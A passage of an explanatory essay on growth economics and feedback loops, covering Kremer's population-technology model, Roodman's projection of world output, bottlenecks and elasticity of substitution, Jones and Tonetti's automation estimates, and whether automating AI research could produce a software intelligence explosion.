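Suppose that β is 1 and that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities by 1 percent. Suppose also that 1 percent more capability speeds up research by 0.6 percent and raises output by 0.5 percent, that 1 percent more training resources raise capabilities by 0.5 percent, and that 1 percent more research computing speeds up progress by 0.5 percent. The three terms are then 0.6 for the research loop and 0.25 each for the loops through training resources and research computing. They sum to 1.1, although each is well below one. Someone who studied only the research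 loop would measure a strength of 0.6 and forecast a slowdown.

These numbers are invented. Cunningham and colleagues' own rough calibration, which covers only the research loop, puts current AI below the threshold, and they expect the wider economic loops to be slower. But output in the model can be the revenue of a single AI company, which spends its earnings on chips and data, rather than the output of the whole economy. That loop is already running, even though AI has so far had little measured effect on national output.

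An estimate for a single technology understates the chance of acceleration if it holds all other technologies fixed, or if a link is too new to show up in past data, as with AI that has only recently begun to do research. But an estimate from historical growth may already include spillovers. In the example with spillovers of 0.4, estimating software's β from its long-run growth alone would give about 0.07 instead of the true value of 1, because improvements in hardware hide most of the diminishing returns. Adding the effect of hardware to that estimate would count it twice.

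### Changing elasticities and missing dates

All these conditions assume constant elasticities. A spillover of 0.5 may shrink once hardware is far ahead of software, or grow if researchers find new uses for the hardware. Liu and Ma also consider a network in which the spillovers change as knowledge accumulates, but their results for that case are approximate and hold only near a path of steady growth. Assuming constant elasticities weakens forecasts of fast loops the most, because the stocks soon move far from the levels at which the elasticities were measured.

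The condition also doesn't determine when the singularity occurs. If we multiply both the software and hardware equations by ten, so that each starts with growth of 50 percent a year, the singularity moves from year 470 to year 47, but the loop strength remains 1.25. When a loop barely passes the threshold, the singularity can be very far off. With spillovers of 0.45 and initial growth of 5 percent, the loop strength is just over 1.01, and the stocks become infinite after about 9,000 years.

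Even these dates rest on the assumption that every improvement takes effect at once. Software can spread in a day, but a chip factory takes years to build, so a feedback loop that needs both is delayed until the factory is built. A minimum delay of this kind rules out a singularity, and the speed of any acceleration then depends on the delays, which the elasticities do not include.

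## Population and technology: a loop that accelerated and then broke

For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people thought of more improvements. This loop may have been strong enough to speed up for thousands of years. The best-known model of it, in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), builds on one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988.

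Lee borrowed the idea that people adopt new methods when land becomes too crowded for the old ones. Michael Kremer objected that rising incomes should then have made people less inventive, but incomes and invention had risen together. He assumed instead that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Ideas cross borders, so this assumption doesn't imply that populous countries must be rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from all over the world.

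### How fixed land can produce acceleration

Land links population to technology. Because its area is fixed, each extra farmer adds less food than the one before. If land's share of output is one third, output is A·N^(2/3), where A is technology and N is the number of people. Income per person is then A/N^(1/3).

Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore keeps returning to subsistence, which requires N to be proportional to A³. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people, who are no richer than before. History fits this fairly well. According to *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable* (Jones, 1999), living standards rose very little for thousands of years despite better technology and a much larger population. Lee estimated that English real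 wages were about the same in 1800 as in 1300.

In the equation for ideas with λ = 1, technology grows at the rate δ·N·A^(−β). Replacing N with A³, in suitable units, makes this rate δ·A^(3−β), so growth accelerates if β is below 3.

Suppose the population has doubled, which takes a 26 percent improvement in technology. Twice as many people are now looking for ideas. If β is 1, ideas have become 26 percent harder to find, so technology grows 59 percent faster than before. If β is 3, ideas have become twice as hard to find, so technology grows at the same rate as before.

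In general, the loop accelerates only if β is below λ divided by land's share of output. Kremer considered one third a generous estimate of that share. He suggested that it might be only a tenth if people also build up capital as the economy grows, which would raise the threshold for β from 3 to 10. The estimate of 3.1 for the modern American economy is well below 10 but just above 3, so the loop would accelerate with a land share of a tenth but not with a share of one third.

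Kremer's rough calculation gave a β of only 0.6, with λ at 1.2. But he assumed that research effort grows as fast as population, about 1 percent a year. The number of researchers has grown much faster, so his β is probably too low for the modern economy.

### A million years of population estimates

Kremer assembled estimates of world population going back to one million BC, long before modern humans existed. Each growth rate in this selection covers the period from the date listed to the next estimate in his full series.

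| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

If β is zero and λ is one, the growth rate of population should be proportional to population itself. Kremer found that population grew about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and that the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the model predicts. When he estimated the exponent instead of fixing it at one, the growth rate was proportional to population to the power of 1.03. Other versions of the test gave exponents between about 0.9 and 1.4. An exponent near 1 corresponds to a p of about 2 in the single-stock equation, well into the range where growth accelerates.

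The same curve could in principle arise if existing knowledge sped up the growth of knowledge and population played no part. Kremer calculated that β would then have to be about −3, so that each doubling of technology made it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth did not become eight times as fast.

He also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These regions then had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

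| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. By chance alone, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order one time in 24.

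The ranking is better evidence than the exact predictions. Kremer's figure for the Americas is more than six times too low, and his calculation requires population to affect growth about six times as strongly as it does in his regression. Larger landmasses also have more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. But the comparison has a major advantage over the regression, because the order of the regions in 1500 does not depend on guesses about how many people lived in the distant past.

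### How the loop broke itself

With a land share of one third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to hold income at subsistence. This is easy when technology improves by 0.01 percent a year, but at 1 percent a year, population would have to grow by 3 percent. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, as David Roodman notes in a post for Open Philanthropy. Even at that pace, population growth could offset technological progress of only 0.7 percent a year.

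An accelerating loop must therefore eventually make people richer. In Kremer's fuller model, higher incomes at first speed up population growth, but beyond a certain income, people have fewer children. When wages rise, parents give up more income for time spent raising children, and when skills pay better, parents tend to have fewer children and educate each one for longer. Demographers call this shift to smaller families the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. At 7.8 billion people, Kremer's regression line implies population growth of about 4 percent a year, but the actual rate in 2020 was about 1 percent.

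This broke the link from output to researchers. Better technology still made people richer, but they no longer responded by having more children, some of whom would have had new ideas. Rich countries partly made up for this by moving a larger share of their workers into research. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years, while their output has multiplied many times. Under the old loop, that much additional output would have made growth much faster.

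### Roodman's projection to infinity

Even if population growth has slowed, total output might still follow the old accelerating pattern. Roodman tested this with estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate depends on output raised to a power B, plus a constant and random shocks. The shocks carry forward, so a plague in one century also delays growth in later ones. B is p − 1 in the single-stock equation, and growth accelerates whenever B is positive.

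His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means each doubling of world output raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. He used the model to simulate thousands of alternative histories. In some, growth takes off before 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

When the simulations start from output in 2019 instead, half of them reach infinity by 2047. That median date has a margin of error of 16 years either way, and shifts to between 2041 and 2060 with other choices of data. Roodman interprets the singularity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, not as a forecast of infinite output. In his view, the economy could grow enormously, or it could collapse if it ruins a resource it depends on.

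He also checked how well the model predicts each date when fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the nineteenth century was a sharper break than the model allows for. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than predicted, as we would expect if the link through population had broken. This is a good reason to distrust the date of 2047. The model estimates one relationship from 12,000 years of data and assumes it still holds, even though extra output no longer leads to extra people as it did for most of that time.

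### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

Hanson had proposed a different reading of the same history ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes world output as three periods of steady exponential growth. The hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 909 years. Industry doubles every 6.3 years, but Hanson thought the change to this mode was still incomplete, which is why the whole economy was doubling only about every 15 years.

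An economy's total growth rate can rise even if the growth rates of its old and new sectors do not. Suppose an old sector produces 1,000 units and grows by 0.1 percent a year, while a new one produces 1 unit and grows by 5 percent a year. Total output grows by 0.1 percent a year at first, 0.6 percent after a century and 4.7 percent after two centuries. Someone who saw only the total might infer a loop with p above 1, even though both sectors have p = 1.

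Hanson's simplest version, a sum of four exponentials, had an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best curve that reaches infinity. It should fit better, since it has eight adjustable numbers and the other curve has only two or three. If the next jump in the growth rate resembles the earlier ones, the economy would still start to double every week or two, or within days according to Hanson's later version, but that extrapolation is based on three past jumps at most.

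Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, has argued that the early figures are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few jumps. One set of uncertainty ranges that Roodman uses is plus or minus 75 percent for AD 1 and plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BC. The long-run series also share sources. Most of this work is based on Angus Maddison's estimates of past output. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison relied heavily on a single population atlas for the years before 1500. Kremer and Roodman both use the same atlas.

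Kremer's appendix illustrates the problem. His main series has 7 million people in 4000 BC, while an older one by the ecologist Edward Deevey has 86.5 million. In Deevey's figures, population grew by 0.07 percent a year for the 4,000 years before that date and by only 0.01 percent a year for the next 4,000, which looks much more like a jump than a smooth acceleration. Kremer's regression still gives almost the same slope with either series. The slope must come mainly from recent centuries, so it is weak evidence of how growth changed before then.

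Garfinkel ran his own regression on population data up to 1700. Plausible exponents ranged from −0.2 to 0.5, where zero means exponential growth, so he could not rule out that population grew at a constant rate before industry. He added that the data were too unreliable for this result to be strong evidence either. He finds it plausible that hunting, farming and industrial societies grew in different ways. For example, farmers could accumulate draft animals and cleared fields, which nomadic hunters could not. Organised research contributed almost nothing until the industrial era.

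Roodman replied that the argument focused too much on whether the growth rate was exactly proportional to size, since any exponent above zero gives acceleration. Garfinkel's range includes many such values. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in jumps, as his own model's trouble with the nineteenth century suggests. But he knew of no simple equation that would produce them, and he noted that Hanson's jumps also lead to an explosion if they continue.

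Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a simpler test of whether growth sped up before industrialization. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. As Christiano acknowledged, the test depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If output only doubled in the 1,500 years after AD 1, the same method gives about 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. In Kremer's main series, population grew about 42-fold over those 10,000 years, which is close enough that the apparent acceleration could be an error in the data.

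Growth is much faster now than it was 10,000 years ago, and the evidence from isolated regions suggests that population contributed to the increase. But we can't tell from the figures whether growth sped up continuously during the farming era, so Kremer's exponent of about one deserves much less confidence than the close fit suggests.

### Which factors respond to output

The loop could break without any change in how hard ideas are to find. In the following table, β is 3.1 and λ is 1 in every case, and the cases differ only in which factors respond to output. Using a modern American β for the distant past is a guess, but it makes the cases comparable.

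| What grows when output grows | Loop strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, while people do the research | 0 | growth depends on the outside supply of researchers |
| Capital, while machines do the research | 0.48 | growth slows |
| Population, with a land share of one third | 0.97 | growth slows very gradually |
| Population and capital, with a land share of one tenth | 3.2 | growth accelerates |

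Roodman reached a similar result with a model in which output is invested in technology, capital, population and skills, while natural resources are fixed and have a share of one tenth. The model is unstable for any β below 10, so it either takes off or decays. He recalculated the American β for this model as 4.0, far below that limit.

The rich economies of the past 150 years fit the first row best. Output still pays for machines, schools and laboratories, but higher output no longer increases the number of potential workers. AI workers could restore that feedback, since a richer economy can build more of them.

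## Bottlenecks and ceilings: loops that weaken as they run

The loop between population and technology broke when richer parents chose to have fewer children. Other loops weaken because they have been running. As one input becomes plentiful, further increases in it add less and less to output, and progress comes to depend on whichever necessary input has grown slowly, which economists call a bottleneck.

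Suppose a job has two steps that each take half a day. If x is the speed of the first step and z the speed of the second, a worker finishes 2/(1/x + 1/z) jobs a day. When both speeds are 1, the worker finishes one job a day. If x rises a thousandfold and z stays at 1, the worker finishes 1.998, so output does not quite double. The elasticity of output with respect to x falls from 0.5 to about 0.001.

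The diminishing returns that β measures make x harder to raise, while a bottleneck limits how much a higher x contributes to the whole system. One part of a system can therefore grow explosively while the growth of the whole slows. In the following table, x follows the earlier equation with p = 1.5 and reaches infinity in year 40, while z stays at 1.

| Year | x | Growth rate of x | Output | Growth rate of output |
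|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 4 | 10% | 1.6 | 2% |
| 30 | 16 | 20% | 1.88 | 1.2% |
| 35 | 64 | 40% | 1.97 | 0.6% |
| 39 | 1,600 | 200% | 1.999 | 0.1% |

Here x grows regardless of output. If improvements in x instead depend on output, the bottleneck weakens the feedback loop too. For example, suppose the loop has a strength of 1.4 when the elasticity of output with respect to x is 0.5. Once x has risen by 80 percent, the elasticity has fallen to 0.36 and the loop strength to one. Acceleration stops there, even if x has not become any harder to improve.

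### The elasticity of substitution

A bottleneck is tighter when the scarce input is harder to replace with other inputs. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. The firms then spend a smaller share of their budget on machines. If σ were above one, they would spend a larger share.

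The two-step job has a σ of 0.5. The general formula with equal weights is Y = (½·x^r + ½·z^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ. z is again 1 in the next table.

| σ | Output when x is 1,000 | Output as x grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below one, every input is essential and output has a ceiling. When it is exactly one, as in the standard models of capital and research above, elasticities stay constant however unbalanced the inputs become. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about which rows of this table describe the economy.

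### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

If steps that take up a fifth of a job's time become instantaneous, the job takes 80 percent as long, and a worker finishes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many jobs. In the same way, when σ is 0.5, unlimited output in tasks that make up a share s of costs multiplies total output by 1/(1 − s). *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the formula for any σ below one as 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). When s is a fifth, total output rises by 10 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 95 percent if σ is 0.75.

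Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited machine output in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Total output would then rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, rise by half if it is 0.5, and more than triple if it is 0.75.

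These figures leave out what happens to the people whose work the machines take over. Suppose two people share the two-step job, one on each step. A machine that makes the first step instantaneous doubles output, and if the idle worker then moves to the second step, output doubles again, so the ceiling is 4 rather than 2. The difference grows with the number of tasks machines take over. Suppose people do every task in an economy until machines can do 95 percent of them without limit. With σ at 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the displaced workers stay idle and about 72-fold if they spread themselves over the remaining 5 percent. Not everyone could retrain as a nurse or an electrician, so the actual gain would lie in between. A bottleneck that rules out endless acceleration can still allow a very large rise in the level of output.

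### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones expand. Economists call this the cost disease because the slow industries become more expensive relative to everything else.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, explains it with two sectors, information and handicrafts. Suppose each starts with half of all workers, productivity grows by 4 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, and σ is 0.5. The economy grows by 2 percent a year at first. As information gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it, and workers move into handicrafts. After 50 years, information employs 27 percent of workers and the economy grows by 1.1 percent a year. After 100 years, it employs 12 percent and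 growth is 0.5 percent.

By then people have more than 12 times as much information as at the start, and 75 percent more handicrafts because so many workers have moved into making them. This supports Coey's (2025) argument against using the cost disease to play down AI. Much of the economy can change radically and living standards can rise a lot even when aggregate growth is slow, so the number of sectors AI makes productive matters more than whether the economy as a whole eventually stagnates.

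The disease occurs only if σ is below one. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, tested this with American data on 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose relative prices fell tended to take a smaller share of spending, as a σ below one implies. The evidence from production is weaker, since the same pattern was only marginally significant in his earlier study of industries.

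Computer chips, for example, now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers and other information technology rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3 percent because prices fell faster than use grew.

### The race between automation and abundance

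The cost disease assumes that slow tasks stay slow, but automation can move them into the fast group. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, first circulated in 2017) analyses what happens as automation keeps moving tasks in this way. In its model, people or machines perform each of many essential tasks, and σ is below one. Automation raises capital's share of income because machines do more of the tasks, while the growing number of machines lowers that share by making their output cheaper.

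If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate. With σ at 0.5, halving the number of tasks left to people eventually quadruples output, because there are half as many slow steps and each has twice as many workers. Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year therefore makes output grow by about 2 percent a year.

For this to work, the economy also has to build enough machines. Suppose people save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and each unit of capital would produce one unit of output a year in an economy run entirely by machines.

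| Remaining tasks automated per year | Long-run growth | Capital's long-run share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 10% | 75% |
| 10% | 15% | 100% |

In the first row, machines end up doing nearly all tasks, yet people still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. In the last row, automation proceeds faster than investment, so the economy comes to behave like the AK model and the bottleneck becomes saving rather than labour.

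Research works in the same way. If machines take over some research tasks only once, Aghion and colleagues find just a level effect, because researchers remain scarce in the other tasks. If automation continues at a constant pace, it has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. With β again at 3.1 and σ at 0.5, λ at 1 and a constant number of researchers, technology grows by 0.65 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks annually. Sustaining 2 percent growth would require automating 3.1 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Automation at a constant pace can replace population growth as the source of steady progress, but it doesn't make growth accelerate.

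Even if machines did every task, ideas could still get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues add that physical limits may hold back an essential input. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get. Economic growth did not speed up over that period, despite the enormous gain in computing speed.

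### Seventy years of automation in America

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this race in the past, using American data on the private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and on five individual industries over shorter periods. Official statistics do not record which tasks machines perform, so they asked an AI model to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in various years. In private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2 percent.

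In Jones and Tonetti's account, automating a task adds almost nothing to productivity at first, because a firm replaces workers with a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business, the productivity of machines at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs.

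They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but no more tasks had been automated. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Better machines would have made the tasks they already did ever cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42 percent.

Two inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The first is σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3 rather than estimating. That is the average in a review of many studies of capital and labour, though recent studies estimate values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are too high for individual tasks, because they include firms' decisions to automate more tasks when machines get cheaper. With σ at 0.1, the loss from freezing automation is still at least 57 percent. The second input, the pace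 of automation, matters more. If the true pace was half what the AI model estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The main historical result therefore depends heavily on a language model's estimates of what machines could do in 1957 or 1987.

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They set β to 3. In one simulation, machines improve as they have in private business, and in the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

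| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Loop strength | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | explosion after 2100 | infinite income before 2060 |

In this table, loop strength describes a version of each simulation in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. With a workforce that grows by 1 percent a year, a strength of 0.95 would eventually support growth of 19 percent a year, but growth is still only 2.5 percent 50 years from now. Even with a strength of about 2, growth takes about 40 years to explode. Essential tasks that improve slowly, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, delay the acceleration in both cases.

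Jones and Tonetti also simulate economies in which people must always do 3 percent of tasks. In the private-business simulation, growth looks the same as in the other economies for about 75 years. It then declines towards 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their own work.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives a reason to expect the delay. Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but a person still has to choose which matrix to invert, and growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come far earlier than in any of Jones's scenarios. The simulations can't settle this disagreement, because their pace of automation is based on past machines, most of which were not AI.

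### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In a paper first circulated in 2015 and published in final form in 2021, Nordhaus proposed a way to look for the acceleration in economic statistics. He defined "singularity" as a rapid, lasting rise in growth driven by information technology. He wrote that the economy "does not run on bits alone", and argued that the central question was whether information can replace other inputs easily enough.

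Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* summarises one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year, and σ is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. Nordhaus looked for six signs that would be expected in advance if an economy were on such a path: easy substitution of capital for labour, faster productivity growth, a rising capital share, a rising ratio of capital to output, a rising share for information capital, and a change in how much productivity growth comes from better capital. Four of the six predictions had the wrong sign in the data, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

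Some results of Nordhaus's tests have since changed. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of private business income rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, as his test requires. The share going to information technology moved in the opposite direction from the one required over most of that period. Productivity is in dispute. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the benefits of AI were starting to arrive. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* counters that the recent improvement has come mainly from falling working hours rather than rising output. In the 1990s acceleration, rising output was the main source from the first year.

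Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows indicators based on Nordhaus's six. The lab warns that even positive readings on every indicator would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

Negative results on Nordhaus's tests are not strong evidence against acceleration either. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy whose growth rate keeps rising for 150 years while capital's share stays constant, because automation and cheaper machines have exactly offsetting effects on that share. Nordhaus's tests would miss much of that acceleration. They work best when σ is above one from the start and worst when machines remove bottlenecks one at a time.

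### Ceilings and growth spurts

Some loops stop because a quantity cannot rise any further. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already reaches 50 percent of the chip's theoretical maximum performance, its efficiency can at most double, no matter how capable the AI that rewrites it. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go, so a measured rate of progress is hard to interpret without some idea of how close the ceiling is.

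A bottleneck can cause a similar stall even in a part of the system that has no ceiling. Suppose training an AI model requires two algorithms, the total compute is the sum of what each uses, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Cunningham and colleagues show that as this algorithm improves, its effect on total efficiency falls towards zero. AI progress speeds up for a while and then slows, which is the growth spurt mentioned earlier.

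Suppose the algorithm that AI can improve accounts for 90 percent of the cost at the start, and nobody improves the other algorithm. The first algorithm initially improves by 10 percent a year and has a β of 0.5, and each 1 percent gain in total efficiency speeds up work on it by 2 percent.

| Year | Efficiency of the improving algorithm | Total efficiency | Growth rate of total efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
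| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5 | 27% |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 42% |
| 10.4 | 100 | 9.2 | 7% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.3% |

The loop starts with a strength of 3.6, far above the threshold, but total efficiency can never exceed 10. By year 8, growth has risen more than fourfold, and an observer might well predict an explosion. Two and a half years later, the neglected algorithm accounts for over 90 percent of the cost and the growth spurt is nearly over.

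These spurts seem likely because AI will not be equally good at every part of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where checking takes many, as in designing a new architecture. But a tenfold gain in efficiency is large, and a better AI may also learn to work on the neglected algorithm, which would start a second spurt from a higher level. Over a long period, a series of spurts could look like continuous acceleration if each arrives before the last has faded.

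### How fast automation has to be

The main reply to arguments from bottlenecks is that a bottleneck may be temporary. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

The research equation gives an idea of how fast that is. Suppose the number of researchers is constant and machines are so plentiful that only the tasks left to people hold research back. Automating 1 percent of those tasks then raises effective research effort by 1/(1 − σ) percent, while a 1 percent improvement in technology makes further ideas β percent harder to find. Growth accelerates only if each 1 percent improvement in technology leads machines to take over more than β(1 − σ)/λ percent of the remaining tasks.

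With λ = 1 and the American β of 3.1, the required figure is 1.6 percent if σ is 0.5 and 2.2 percent if σ is 0.3. With the β of 0.2 for chip density, it is only 0.1 percent if σ is 0.5. To meet the condition, automation has to speed up along with technology. If machines take over the same percentage of the remaining tasks every year, growth settles at a steady rate, however high that percentage is. If people must always keep some of the tasks, the condition eventually fails.

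Jones and Tonetti have a similar rule of thumb for the whole economy. They divide the pace of automation by 1 − σ and add the 0.5 percent a year by which they assume people improve. The loop exceeds the threshold if the sum is greater than output growth of 3 percent. With σ at 0.3, this requires machines to take over more than 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and the measured rate for private business is 1.7 percent. With σ at 0.5, the requirement falls to 1.25 percent, well below the measured rate. Because both σ and the measured rate are in doubt, we can't tell from the historical record which side of the threshold the economy is on.

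Better measurements of three quantities would narrow this down. Economists need estimates of σ for tasks within research, since the few that exist, such as those for how well labour can replace computing power in AI experiments, are inconclusive. They also need dated records of which tasks AI performs without help, in place of an AI model's retrospective estimates, to show whether the remaining tasks are being automated as quickly as earlier ones were. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much of their research budget goes to people, experiments and running AI, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. If people's share of the budget rises as AI systems improve, human work is limiting the gains from cheap machine work. A falling share would mean that automation is advancing fast enough to outweigh the bottleneck. A constant share would fit either steady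 or accelerating growth, so economists would need the task records as well to interpret the budget figures.

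## AI that improves AI: is the loop above the threshold?

AI research may be the first field in which machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough to meet these conditions. Software can improve without new factories, so much of the debate is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. This is a demanding test because it excludes better chips and a richer economy, which would strengthen the feedback.

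### From better algorithms to more researchers

In the ideas equation, let A be algorithmic efficiency. If AI does all the research, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much of it, so research effort is proportional to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises only if λ is greater than β. The strength of the loop is therefore λ/β. With λ at 1, this strength would be 0.32 if AI software resembled the American economy as a whole, where β is about 3.1, and 5 if it resembled chip density, where β is about 0.2.

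Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with AI researchers that write papers. At first the chips can run only one researcher, which writes a paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If each requires one and a half times as many (2, 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but λ/β is 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second.

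Full automation would also bring a one-time jump in research effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computation to run than today's models. Forethought points out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

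The jump sets the loop's starting speed, and λ/β determines whether the loop then speeds up or slows down. In another of Forethought's examples, software doubles in the first month after full automation. If λ/β is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. If λ/β is 3, the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A is safest for inference efficiency, the amount of work a model does per unit of computing power. But most of the data are about training efficiency, which lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that gains in training efficiency also raise research effort in proportion, but acknowledge this is questionable.

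### Estimates of λ/β

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made an early attempt to measure λ/β for software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its efficiency by the computing power it needs to reach a given playing strength, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of the people publishing in each.

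| Field | λ/β | 90% range | Growth in efficiency divided by growth in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
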